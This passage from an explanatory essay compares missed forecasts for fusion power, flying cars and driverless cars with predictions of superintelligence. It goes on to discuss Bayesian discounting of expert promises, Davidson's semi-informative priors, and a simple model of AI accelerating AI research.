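The boldest promise comes from Helion, a company in Washington State that says it will supply Microsoft with fusion electricity by 2028. In February 2026 it announced that its prototype, Polaris, had heated plasma to 150 million degrees and produced measurable fusion from deuterium and tritium, according to OKDIARIO's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa*. Producing measurable fusion is much easier than generating more electricity than the machine uses.

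Helion plans to recover electricity directly from the expanding plasma, without a turbine. Its chief executive says that power electronics lose 5–10% of the electricity passing through them, and that halving the losses could double a plant's output, according to UA.News' *Helion receives $175M for semiconductors and $50M in investment*. This implies a margin so thin that a machine slightly worse than planned could have nothing to sell. For example, if 100 units of electricity pass through the machine, 10 are lost and fusion adds 15, the plant has 5 to sell, but if only 5 are lost, it has 10.

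The 2028 date already looks doubtful. In September, *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that Helion was quietly hedging on its timeline. A month later, UA.News still gave 2028 as the target.

Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, says that no fusion plant will be connected to a grid in the next five to ten years. He works for a slower public project and may underrate its private rivals, though those companies need to impress investors and may be too optimistic about their own prospects. The Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026) also disputes publicity that promises commercial fusion within 10 to 20 years.

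SPARC should settle part of this argument within a few years, since its gain will be easy to measure. It will take longer to learn whether fusion can provide the "economically competitive" power that the 1976 plan called for, because someone will first have to run a plant for years.

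## Why flying cars did not arrive, and driverless cars came late

Engineers built working flying cars more than seventy years ago, whereas no one has built a fusion power station. The American government certified two of the designs in the 1950s, but hardly anyone bought the cars.

### The promises and the machines

In November 1926 the magazine *Popular Science* told its readers that experts expected them all to be flying their own machines soon. Popular Science's *Looking back at Henry Ford’s Flivver* (2001) reprints part of the story, which described Henry Ford's new "sky flivver", a single-seat plane that weighed only 350 pounds. The experts thought foolproof planes would win the public's confidence, and mass production would then lower prices, as it had for cars. Ford's company flew at least three versions of the flivver but never sold it. Ford lost his enthusiasm in 1928, when one crashed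 and killed its pilot.

Ford did not give up on the idea. His best-known prediction is "Mark my word: A combination airplane and motor car is coming", which The Henry Ford's *Henry Ford Quotations* (2025) traces to *Forbes* magazine of 1 March 1940. Writers often add "You may smile. But it will come", but *Popular Science* says only that he is reputed to have said this. Ford gave no date for this prediction, and it was not bold, because the inventor Waldo Waterman had already flown such a machine in 1937. Ford went further in 1941, when he told the *Detroit Times* he could imagine a time when "almost every family will have a small plane in their back yard", which is what people have in mind when they ask where their flying car is.

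The first flying car to win government approval was Robert Fulton's Airphibian, in 1950. Its driver left the wings, tail and propeller at the airport and drove away. Google Arts & Culture calls it a technical success that failed in the market, partly because of the compromises between a car and a plane and the company's financial trouble.

Moulton Taylor's Aerocar could tow its wings behind it like a trailer and change from car to plane in under fifteen minutes. The engine wouldn't start unless the pilot had connected everything properly. Taylor finished the prototype in 1949 and won certification in December 1956, but he built only six, according to the Museum of Flight's *Taylor Aerocar III*. *The Aerocar, a combination car and plane, makes its first public flight* (Cipalla, 2019) reports that certification took nearly eight years, about $750,000 and some 700 hours of flying. One manufacturer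 was willing to mass-produce the Aerocar if Taylor could collect 500 orders, but he got only about half that many.

He had another chance in 1970, when Ford studied the market and estimated that it could sell about 25,000 Aerocars a year. Ford turned the project down because of new safety and environmental rules, and because it worried about thousands of ordinary people flying over cities. Even that estimate was tiny compared with the more than eight million new cars Americans were buying each year.

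### Why flying is harder than driving

A plane should be light, but a light vehicle is dangerous in traffic. Cipalla says other designers had failed to solve this problem before Taylor made the wings detachable. A flying car also has to carry the weight of its road equipment when it flies, and store or tow its wings when it drives. A buyer could usually do better with an ordinary plane and car.

A car with wings also needs a runway. To take off from a driveway, it would have to hover, which takes a lot of power. A rotor holds a machine up by pushing air down. If air passes through the rotor at speed *v*, the rotor moves a mass ρ*Av* of air every second, where ρ is the air's density and *A* is the area the blades sweep. In the ideal case, the air ends up moving at 2*v*, so the thrust is *T* = 2ρ*Av*². The power is thrust times the speed through the rotor, *Tv*, which equals √(*T*³/(2ρ*A*)).

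A 1,000 kg vehicle with 10 m² of rotor needs about 9,810 newtons of thrust to hover. At sea level, where a cubic meter of air has a mass of about 1.225 kg, the rotor has to move air through itself at 20 meters a second to produce that thrust, which takes 196 kW before any losses. A car needs about 20 kW to cruise. Ten minutes of hovering would use about 33 kWh, enough to drive an electric car roughly 100 miles.

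A bigger rotor would need less power, but it wouldn't fit on the road. A single rotor of 10 m² is already about 3.6 meters across, the width of an American traffic lane. Halving the power would require four times the area, or a rotor more than 7 meters across.

Wings need much less power than rotors. The Aerocar III weighed about 950 kg loaded and flew on a 143-horsepower (107 kW) engine. Modern air taxis try to combine the advantages of both designs by taking off on rotors and cruising on wings, but this makes them more complicated.

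Physics Today's *Where's my flying car?* (2017) quotes the MIT engineer John Leonard, who said of a Silicon Valley start-up, "Gravity is a formidable adversary." Vertical flight does take a lot of power, but gravity can't be the whole reason flying cars did not arrive. Helicopters have hovered for more than eighty years, and plenty of cars have engines that produce more than 196 kW.

The other obstacles mainly concern the neighbors and the driver. In the example above, the air below the rotor would in theory reach about 90 miles an hour, which would be unpleasant on a suburban street even if the rotor were silent. The pilot also needs far more training than a driver. A flying car that breaks down while hovering falls, whereas a car on the road can usually roll to a stop. Private flying in the United States has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours. At 120 miles an hour, that is one per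 12 million miles, compared with roughly one death per 100 million miles on American roads.

### Hall's case against regulation

The scientist J. Storrs Hall argues in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* that regulation and culture stopped flying cars more than physics did. Seliger (2020), in a piece also titled *Where Is My Flying Car?*, quotes him as saying that they dammed up "the normal flow of experimentation in high power technology". Thierer, summarizing the argument sympathetically in *How To Get the Future We Were Promised*, writes that the future of *The Jetsons* was within our grasp until somebody took it away.

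According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, Hall also argues that economic growth slowed after the 1970s because energy use stopped growing. He attributes this to the failure to switch to nuclear power, which he blames on excessive regulation and what he calls "green fundamentalism". If energy were cheap and plentiful, the 196 kW would matter much less.

According to Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022), he also argues that Americans became more averse to risk and sued aircraft makers far more often, which ruined the market for private planes. A new Cessna cost $25,000 in 1980 and now costs over $300,000, according to Miller's Book Review's *The Future Wants to Know*. Consumer prices have roughly quadrupled since 1980, so the plane costs about three times what inflation alone would explain. Lawsuits, better instruments and the higher cost of building planes in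 small numbers may each account for part of the increase.

Some of the Aerocar's history supports Hall's explanation. Taylor spent years on certification, and new rules were among Ford's reasons for rejecting it in 1970. But Taylor had already failed to find 500 buyers before the lawsuits and most of the regulation that Hall blames. Hall's explanation is also largely about American law and culture, but countries with different courts don't have flying cars either.

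Ultralights are a better test of his theory. American rules allow people to fly these very light single-seaters for recreation without a pilot's license or a certified aircraft, as long as they stay away from towns. Kitty Hawk, the start-up Leonard was talking about, designed its first Flyer for this category, but the company closed in 2022 without creating a mass market. The test is imperfect because nobody can legally commute over a city in an ultralight, but it suggests that cheaper certification alone wouldn't have made personal aircraft common.

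Seliger thinks the best explanation is a simpler one, that flying is hard, uses a lot of energy and makes mistakes catastrophic, and that people are bad enough at driving in two dimensions. An Asia Times review of Hall's book adds that we already have "flying buses". Airliners gave people most of what they wanted from flight, with trained pilots and the cost split among passengers, so a personal flying machine had less to add.

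Hall is probably right that rules and lawsuits made private flying more expensive and discouraged some experiments. But his case is stronger for the decline of small planes since 1980 than for flying cars, which had already failed to sell by then.

### Electric air taxis

Several companies now have electric aircraft that take off vertically. Joby, in California, is one of the furthest along. Its aircraft has six rotors and carries a pilot and four passengers, according to Gulf News' *Joby, Archer ramp up air taxi certification, production drive* (2026).

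Joby still can't carry paying passengers in the aircraft in the United States, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hasn't certified the design. By 30 October 2026, Joby had finished three of the five certification stages and 83% of its own work on the fourth, while the FAA had finished 78% of its share. These figures come from Asianet Newsable's *JOBY Stock Rises After Hours On Q3 Revenue Beat* (2026), which also reports that Joby had 17 aircraft in production. Joby's third-quarter revenue was $55 million, mostly from Blade, a passenger service that flies conventional aircraft.

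Earlier in 2026, Joby expected to begin commercial flights by the end of December, according to the headline of Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End* (2026). On 12 November, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (Ryan, 2026) reported that Joby and its rival Archer had both postponed their first American passenger flights to 2027.

The Chinese company EHang is further along in its home country. Its small aircraft carries two passengers and no pilot. Chinese regulators certified the design in 2023, and in 2025 they allowed two operators to carry paying passengers.

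Even if all three companies succeed, they won't have fulfilled Ford's promise. Their aircraft can't drive on roads, and passengers will book flights between landing sites instead of keeping one at home. The service will be more like a quieter helicopter taxi, which would satisfy people who wanted to fly over traffic but not those who wanted to own a flying car.

### What people promised about driverless cars

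Driverless cars are a closer comparison for AI than flying cars are, because the cars already existed and the missing part was software that could drive them. Company leaders also predicted when driverless cars would arrive, and many of their dates fell between 2017 and 2020.

| Said in | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | In 2017 selected people near Phoenix got rides, with an employee at the wheel |
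| 2015 | Chris Urmson, who led Google's project: his team aims to spare his 11-year-old son from needing a driver's license in four and a half years | The public got driverless rides in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
| 2016 | Elon Musk: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the deadline |
| 2017 | General Motors: driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis in 2024 |
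| 2019 | Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla started with a few cars in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |

Brin's prediction was nearly right if rides with an employee at the wheel count. Urmson's team met its goal about thirteen months late, and only in one group of suburbs; teenagers elsewhere still needed a license. Musk's promise of a million cars was much further off.

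### Why the last part took so long

A driverless car can perform impressively in a demonstration long before it is ready to drive unsupervised. If it meets a situation it can't handle once every 10,000 miles, it will complete a 20-mile demonstration 99.8% of the time, and the passengers will reasonably think the problem is nearly solved. But a fleet that drives three million miles a week will meet such situations 300 times a week. Engineers can fix the common failures quickly because they see them every day. The rare ones differ from one another, and engineers may need millions of miles of driving to discover them.

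Two accidents show how strange these situations can be. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road at night. Federal investigators found that Uber hadn't designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The employee who was supposed to be watching the road was looking at her phone. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, then tried to pull over while she was still underneath. California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks.

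Proving that a driverless car is safe is a separate problem. If human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, a company has to drive about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars do at least as well. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need almost fourteen years. The company would have to start again, at least in part, whenever it changed the software enough to make the old miles irrelevant. Crashes with injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can measure their rate sooner. Even so, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, didn't reach 100 million driverless miles until July 2025, sixteen years after the project began.

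### Driverless taxis in 2026

After that slow start, the service has grown quickly. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 a week less than two years later (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*, 2026). By then it had about 3,000 cars in ten American cities, seven of which it had opened within the previous year. The addition of Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought it to 14 cities by 2 September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five cities within a week, a little more than the area of Chicago (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

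How late driverless taxis were depends on the city. They were promised for 2017, but reached part of the Phoenix area three years late and Denver nine years late. Most Americans still can't call one. Waymo has to learn each new city's roads and weather, satisfy local officials, and find somewhere to charge and clean the cars, so driverless cars have no single arrival date.

Other companies are further behind in the United States. Liberal.gr reports that Tesla lacks the permits for fully driverless service in California, and that Zoox, Motional and Avride hoped to start charging for rides during 2026. Pony.ai and WeRide already charge for rides, but not in the United States.

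Driverless cars still have trouble in rare situations. Federal agencies are investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, and San Francisco officials worry about stranded cars that police or firefighters have to move. Waymo's service is also still small. Uber's customers take 500,000 trips in less than half an hour.

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to its newest figures. That was its busiest month in the state, but Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, points out that its cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger. Waymo has shown that it can run taxis without drivers, but it will have to carry passengers on more of those miles to make the taxis a good business.

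## What unfulfilled technology promises show about superintelligence

By Homi Bhabha's forecast, fusion power is about fifty years late. Hardly anyone ever bought a flying car, and driverless taxis opened to the public near Phoenix three years after the date Sergey Brin had suggested. People often mention such cases to cast doubt on superintelligence without spelling out their argument, which goes roughly like this:

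1. Experts promised fusion power, flying cars and other technologies by certain dates.
2. The technologies did not arrive by those dates.
3. Promises of superintelligence are similar.
4. So we should discount promises of superintelligence.

Some experts made such promises, but others, such as Edward Teller, were much more cautious about fusion. So Bhabha's mistake is weak evidence about physicists in general.

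Although the technologies did not arrive on time, engineers did build flying cars, which then failed to sell. Flying cars are therefore a poor comparison for superintelligence, because the disputed forecasts are about whether someone will build it, and its existence would be worrying even if it had few customers.

Whether promises of superintelligence resemble those of fusion power and flying cars depends on the details of each technology. Even if they do, the argument supports only the conclusion that promises of superintelligence deserve little weight. It doesn't show that superintelligence must be far away, though many people draw that conclusion.

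### Broken promises and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise the probability of a claim given new evidence. The size of the revision depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose someone knows only that 10 of 100 technologies will arrive within twenty years. She should give each of them a 10% chance of arriving in that time. She then hears experts announce that one of them is coming soon.

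Suppose 10 out of 100 technologies are near, and experts say "soon" about 90% of the near ones and 10% of the others. They will say it about 9 near technologies and 9 distant ones. Half of their "soon" predictions are about near technologies, so someone who hears one should raise her estimate that the technology is near from 10% to 50%.

If the experts are more excitable and say "soon" for 60% of the distant technologies, they will say it for 9 near ones and 54 distant ones, so her estimate should rise only to about 14%. If they say "soon" 90% of the time, whether the technology is near or distant, they will say it for 9 near ones and 81 distant ones, and her estimate should stay at 10%.

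So a worthless promise leaves her estimate at 10%. A promise should lower it only if experts make such promises more often about distant technologies than about near ones. If they made them about 60% of near technologies and 90% of distant ones, for example, her estimate should fall to about 7%. This might happen if teams close to success kept quiet to protect their secrets while struggling teams talked to attract money. But it doesn't describe AI well, because the companies with the best models also make some of the boldest claims.

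Weak promises can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose ten experts each say "soon" about 90% of near technologies and 60% of distant ones. If all ten independently say "soon" about a technology, a 10% estimate that it is near should rise to about 87%. If nine of them are repeating the tenth, it should rise only to 14%. Some recent statements about superintelligence are repetitions, such as Geoffrey Hinton's, which he based on Paul Christiano's.

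Discounting promises also leaves other evidence untouched. A person can ignore everything company leaders say and still have to explain METR's measurements.

A stronger argument from fusion and flying cars is that the starting figure for superintelligence should be lower than 10%. If ambitious technologies usually take a century, we should start by expecting superintelligence to take a long time too. But that argument needs a fair sample of technologies, and these two are a biased sample because people remember them for not having arrived yet.

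### Denials that came too early

The Future of Life Institute answers the examples of fusion and flying cars with two famous dismissals that proved wrong. In one, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting on 11 September 1933 that people who hoped to get power from atoms were talking "moonshine". According to the institute, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. Scientists discovered fission at the end of 1938, and Enrico Fermi's reactor was running by the end of 1942.

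The newspapers made Rutherford sound more certain than he may have been. In New Zealand, the Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933) reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a more careful version, in which he spoke of what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". This version was true in 1933. His colleagues Cockcroft and Walton had split lithium nuclei with protons, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than the reactions released.

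Historians also disagree about Rutherford's motives. Badash and colleagues think he was probably irritated by wild speculation. The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes, suggests that Rutherford saw a terrible weapon coming and deliberately disguised the prospect for as long as he could. If Jenkin is right, the "moonshine" remark wasn't a mistaken forecast. His view has some support, since Rutherford publicly hoped in 1916 that nobody would release the atom's energy before people learned to live in peace. But Rutherford also once assured an old friend that if releasing this energy were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". That sounds like honest doubt, though he could have changed his mind after James Chadwick found the neutron in 1932.

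The history before 1933 matters more for the analogy than Rutherford's motives. Badash and colleagues describe three decades of excitement about atomic energy. In 1900 the chemist Henry Bolton wondered whether bicycles would soon have radium lamps. Newspapers then claimed that the energy in an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. In 1922 Francis Aston said the hydrogen in a pint of water could send an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back.

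By 1933 none of this had come about, so a skeptic could have made the argument that people now make with fusion. She would have been right to distrust the promises but wrong to conclude that atomic energy was far away, because Fermi's reactor was only nine years off. But the process Aston described during the same period of hype, the conversion of hydrogen into helium, is fusion, and we are still waiting for that.

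The institute's other example is weaker. In January 1956 Richard Woolley, Britain's new Astronomer Royal, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge". Pharos (1956), a columnist in *The Spectator*, said he deserved a medal for it. But Woolley objected mainly to the cost. According to Watson, in *Reaching for the Stars*, he said he didn't think anybody would ever "put up enough money". Dworetsky, of University College London, wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that Woolley knew about plans to launch small satellites and thought going to the Moon would cost "as much as a major war". In Dworetsky's view, Woolley's only mistake was not foreseeing that a major power would spend that much for prestige.

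Astronauts landed on the Moon thirteen years later, but no one has yet traveled to another planet, so Woolley's forecast, read literally, has held for seventy years. He underestimated demand, while the promoters of flying cars overestimated it.

Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. *Great Aviation Quotes* traces the story to a speech Wilbur gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal. We have only his word for the earlier remark, and the story suited the occasion. But if he remembered correctly, even a man two years from flying couldn't tell how close he was.

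Neither broken promises nor foolish denials show how often experts are wrong, so whole sets of forecasts are better evidence.

### Forecasts scored as a set

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?"

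*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts had come true. The best predictions included widespread business use of computers and television broadcasts directly from satellites to homes. Among the worst were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, so Muehlhauser thinks they were hugely overconfident. He adds that the people judging the forecasts had no others from the same period for comparison, so we can't tell how hard the questions were.

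Kahn and Wiener's record gives a better idea than fusion does of how much to discount a confident futurist. If that record were typical, a forecast that sounded 90% certain would come true about half the time. But Albright found that about 80% of their predictions about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field.

He suggests that people in 1967 could already see computers getting steadily better and cheaper, and that such trends make long-range forecasts easier. The economist John Kay similarly writes in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much progress in transport, materials and medicine, and too little only in electronics. Both findings can be true, because a prediction for 2000 counts as correct even if the technology arrives twenty years early.

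A study of military technology found the same pattern. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 predictions for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the predictions for accuracy, with partial credit allowed. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Predictions about information technologies, such as sensors and electronic warfare, scored 0.87, while those about physical technologies, such as weapons and vehicles, scored 0.65.

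These scores are generous. A technology counted as available if any advanced country had built a complete system and tested it, or if someone was selling it, even if hardly anyone used it. By that rule, a 1926 prediction that flying cars would exist thirty years later would have earned full marks. The list also included one forecast that an aircraft would carry an electromagnetic gun and another that no vehicle or aircraft would, so if one was wrong, the other was likely to be right.

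Kott and Perconti also cite a 2013 study by Fye and others that found forecasts much less accurate, with only 14% of technology forecasts made eleven or more years ahead succeeding. The main reason for the difference may be that Fye and his colleagues scored the date. They required the event to occur within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 2026 for 2046 would succeed only if the event happened between 2040 and 2052. Forecasters may therefore be fairly good at predicting what people will eventually build but bad at predicting when.

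We shouldn't simply apply computing's good record to superintelligence. Herbert Simon's failed prediction was also about computers. Business computers already existed in 1967, so Kahn and Wiener had to predict only that they would spread, which is much easier than predicting a machine that surpasses every expert. Kott and Perconti also didn't count the technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them. They call this a serious gap, because a country can suffer as much from a weapon it failed to foresee as from one that never came.

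### What seventy years without AGI shows

Another approach is to ignore the promises and estimate the chance of success after a long series of failures. The simplest method is a rule by the mathematician Laplace. If something has failed *n* times in a row and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the rule gives it a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding on the next try.

Suppose each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 counts as a try at building AGI. That makes 70 failures by 2026 and leaves 74 tries before the end of 2100. Laplace's rule gives a chance of 74/145, or about 51%, that at least one will succeed.

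*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) explains why this is too optimistic. The rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. Hardly any ambitious research project succeeds that quickly. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of what counts as a try. Counting each month instead of each year raises the chance within ten years to 99%.

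Davidson keeps the basic method but chooses a more sensible chance for the first year. His version, with the setting he prefers for how quickly to learn from failure, gives the following chance of success within the next *m* years:

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Here 1/*N* is the chance of success in the first year. Laplace's rule sets *N* to 2. Davidson prefers about 300, which gives a 74/443, or about 17%, chance of success by 2100.

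Seventy years of failure are only a small part of the reason this figure is low. Before research began, a first-year chance of 1/300 would have implied a 20% chance of success within the next 74 years. After the failures, the chance for the 74 years from now is still 17%. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures lower it from 99% to 51%. The failures since 1956 should therefore reduce the confidence of someone who expected AGI almost immediately much more than that of someone who always expected a long wait.

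Davidson bases the figure of 1/300 on past projects and a good deal of judgment. He considers the most relevant comparison to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. He lists 11 major advances, which took a median of 75 years, but all of them succeeded, so he assumes only a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to 1/300. Other comparisons give him higher or lower figures, and he calls all of these arguments fairly weak. His preferred range is 1/1,000 to 1/100, which would put the chance by 2100 between 6% and 30%.

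Counting calendar years also gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. If each increase in researcher-years or computing power counts as a try instead, the field now makes many more tries a year. In 2021 Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% using calendar years, 8% using researcher-years and 15% using computing power. After combining these methods and allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

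A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of the method, calls the approach useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" with a sensible probability. Davidson replies to this kind of objection that the trials don't have to be real. He says they are a convenient way to spread probability over how much effort AGI might take, and that other ways give similar results if the assumptions are similar. This is a reasonable defense of the formula, but the assumptions still determine the answer.

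The larger limitation is that Davidson's method deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do. He imagines someone who has lived in isolation since 1956 and hears once a year how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI has not arrived. She doesn't know that AI can now write software or prove new theorems. In 2021, Davidson thought that leaving out AI's capabilities made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Lowering the estimates for that reason is much harder to justify in 2026.

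The formula puts the chance of AGI in the next twenty years at 22% with Laplace's rule and 5% with a first-year chance of 1/300. The 10% in the earlier example falls between these, so it was a reasonable starting point. Davidson defines AGI as software that does virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person, so the chance of superintelligence over the same period should be somewhat lower.

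### Fusion, flying cars and AI compared

How much fusion and flying cars should lower our estimate also depends on how closely AI resembles them.

| | Fusion power | Flying cars | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products along the way | No fusion electricity to sell | Ordinary planes and helicopters, which met much of the demand | Chatbots and coding agents with paying customers |
| Investment | Public budgets that shrank, then private money in the 2020s | Small firms, until the recent air taxis | Huge private spending on chips and data centers |
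| Speed of experiment | Decades between the largest machines | Years to certify a design | Days or weeks for many experiments |
| Measured progress | Tokamak record doubled every 1.7 years, then stopped in 1995 | No single measure | METR's time horizon doubles every four to seven months |
| Demand | For electricity, which other plants also supply | About half of the 500 orders Taylor needed | For almost any kind of mental work |

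The most important difference is probably that companies can sell AI long before it reaches superintelligence. A tokamak that reaches half the conditions needed for a power plant produces nothing that anyone will buy, so governments had to fund fusion on faith in the final result. An AI that can do half of a programmer's work already earns money, which companies can spend on the next model. This partly protects AI from the kind of budget cuts that delayed fusion. But investors are also paying for future abilities, and if they lost confidence, revenue from customers might not cover the cost of ever larger data centers.

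Useful products can also weaken demand for the original goal, as airliners did for flying cars. Customers might be happy with an AI that handles routine office work and see no need for one that surpasses every scientist. This seems less likely than it was with flying cars, because a better AI researcher or drug designer would be valuable even to a company that already had a good one. But governments might object to superintelligence because of the danger to the public, much as Ford worried about thousands of amateurs flying over cities.

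AI also has the advantage of fast experiments, which let researchers correct their mistakes while they still remember making them. This advantage shrinks if the most important experiments are full-scale training runs. Fusion researchers could also test small ideas quickly, but this didn't help much once progress depended on building ever larger tokamaks.

Progress toward fusion was in one respect easier to measure than progress toward superintelligence. Physicists knew roughly what conditions a power plant needed, so they could say how far they had to go, whereas nobody knows what time horizon would amount to superintelligence.

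AI resembles driverless cars more than fusion or flying cars, because in both cases the missing part is mostly software and partial success is valuable. Brin forecast self-driving cars within five years and they took about eight, while Bhabha forecast fusion within twenty and it will take at least 71. A ten-year forecast of superintelligence, stretched in the same proportions, would become 16 years on Brin's record and at least 35 on Bhabha's. Each figure rests on a single case, which is a poor basis for a forecast, and the gap between them shows how much the analogy depends on the example we pick.

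### Whether the last steps are the hardest

Skeptics can make a better argument without relying on anyone's promises. They can accept that AI has made rapid, measurable progress but argue that the last steps may be the hardest. People who extrapolated from good data on fusion and driverless cars were wrong, because tokamak progress stalled after 1995 and driverless cars took years to get from impressive demonstrations to a public service.

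AI shows signs of a similar difficulty. For example, Ramez Naam found slow growth in the tasks OpenAI's agents complete reliably, but quick gains at lower success rates. We would expect this if AI were following the path of driverless cars, where developers solved the common problems early and were left with a long list of rare ones.

The comparison with driverless cars is limited, though, because a car has to get nearly everything right, while a researcher can be wrong most of the time and still be very productive if someone can tell which ideas worked. So unreliability should delay AI less in fields where people can check results easily. It is a much bigger obstacle to running a company or planning a military campaign, where a single bad decision can be disastrous and may go unnoticed for years.

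The last steps can also be easy. In 1933 physicists had no rising trend in atomic power to extend, and Rutherford's colleagues were still putting far more energy into their machine than they got out. They lacked a reaction that kept itself going, and once physicists knew about fission, they built a reactor in about four years. If AI is missing one good idea, as Yann LeCun thinks, its last steps could be just as quick. They could take much longer if it is missing dozens of small ones, unless AI finds most of those itself.

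## Whether AI that does AI research brings the date closer

AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, including code for its own successors, whereas physicists learned about plasma from each better tokamak but still had to design the next one themselves. If each AI makes the next one arrive sooner, forecasts that extend the past trend will put superintelligence too late, possibly by decades. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, in some economic models many years of progress at today's rate take only months.

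A technology can help build its successor without causing runaway progress, though. Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades, yet chips didn't improve faster and faster, because each improvement was also harder to find than the last. The outcome for AI depends on whether its help with research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

### The two effects in a formula

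A simple model treats the quality of AI software as a single number, *S*, which measures how much useful work the software gets out of a fixed stock of chips. Research labor is *L*. Software then improves at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1−β) · *L*^λ

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and labor stays constant, each doubling of *S* takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. The exponent λ measures how much extra labor helps. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results.

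If AI does all the research, software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips, so *L* grows in proportion to *S*. Each doubling of *S* then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. The table shows how long ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first takes a year.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
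|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years |
| 0 | The same | 10 years |
| −0.3 | 1.23 times | 30 years |

In the first case, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. Real software would reach some limit first, but it might be far beyond human ability by then. In the last case, the tenth doubling alone takes six and a half years. The values of λ − β in these two cases differ by only 0.5.

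The formula also assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, doubling *S* less than doubles *L*, so the loop is weaker. As AI takes over more of the work, the loop gets stronger even if λ and β never change. Naam estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he was right about the loop at the time, it could still become self-sustaining, but AI would first have to take over much more of the research.

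In February, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simplified, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Project's model. It put 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, several years later than the project's own dates. In METR's *Notes* in July, his colleagues Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a paper on whether the feedback from AI doing AI research could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

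### Whether researchers would run out of chips

If labor keeps growing while the stock of chips stays the same, researchers spend more of their time waiting for experiments, and λ falls. If β is 0.5 and λ starts at 0.7, each doubling is quicker than the last, as in the first row of the table. If a shortage of chips then pushes λ down to 0.2, each doubling becomes slower than the last, as in the bottom row. An explosion could therefore start and then die out.

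In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Tadepalli (2026) cites figures from a model by Ryan Greenblatt. If AI makes each researcher 1.3 times as fast, overall progress speeds up by 10–12%. If it makes them seven times as fast, progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.6. That factor would be about 2.2 if further gains in speed helped just as much as the first. The lower figure is what we would expect if faster researchers spent more of their time waiting for experiments.

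Tadepalli's figures also imply that λ is about 0.5. He calculates that a company whose AI had made its researchers seven times as fast would rather fire 98% of them than give up the AI, so having fifty times as many researchers is worth about as much as making them seven times as fast. If he is right, fully automated research would accelerate only if β were below 0.5. But this value of λ comes from a model's assumptions, not from measurements at Anthropic.

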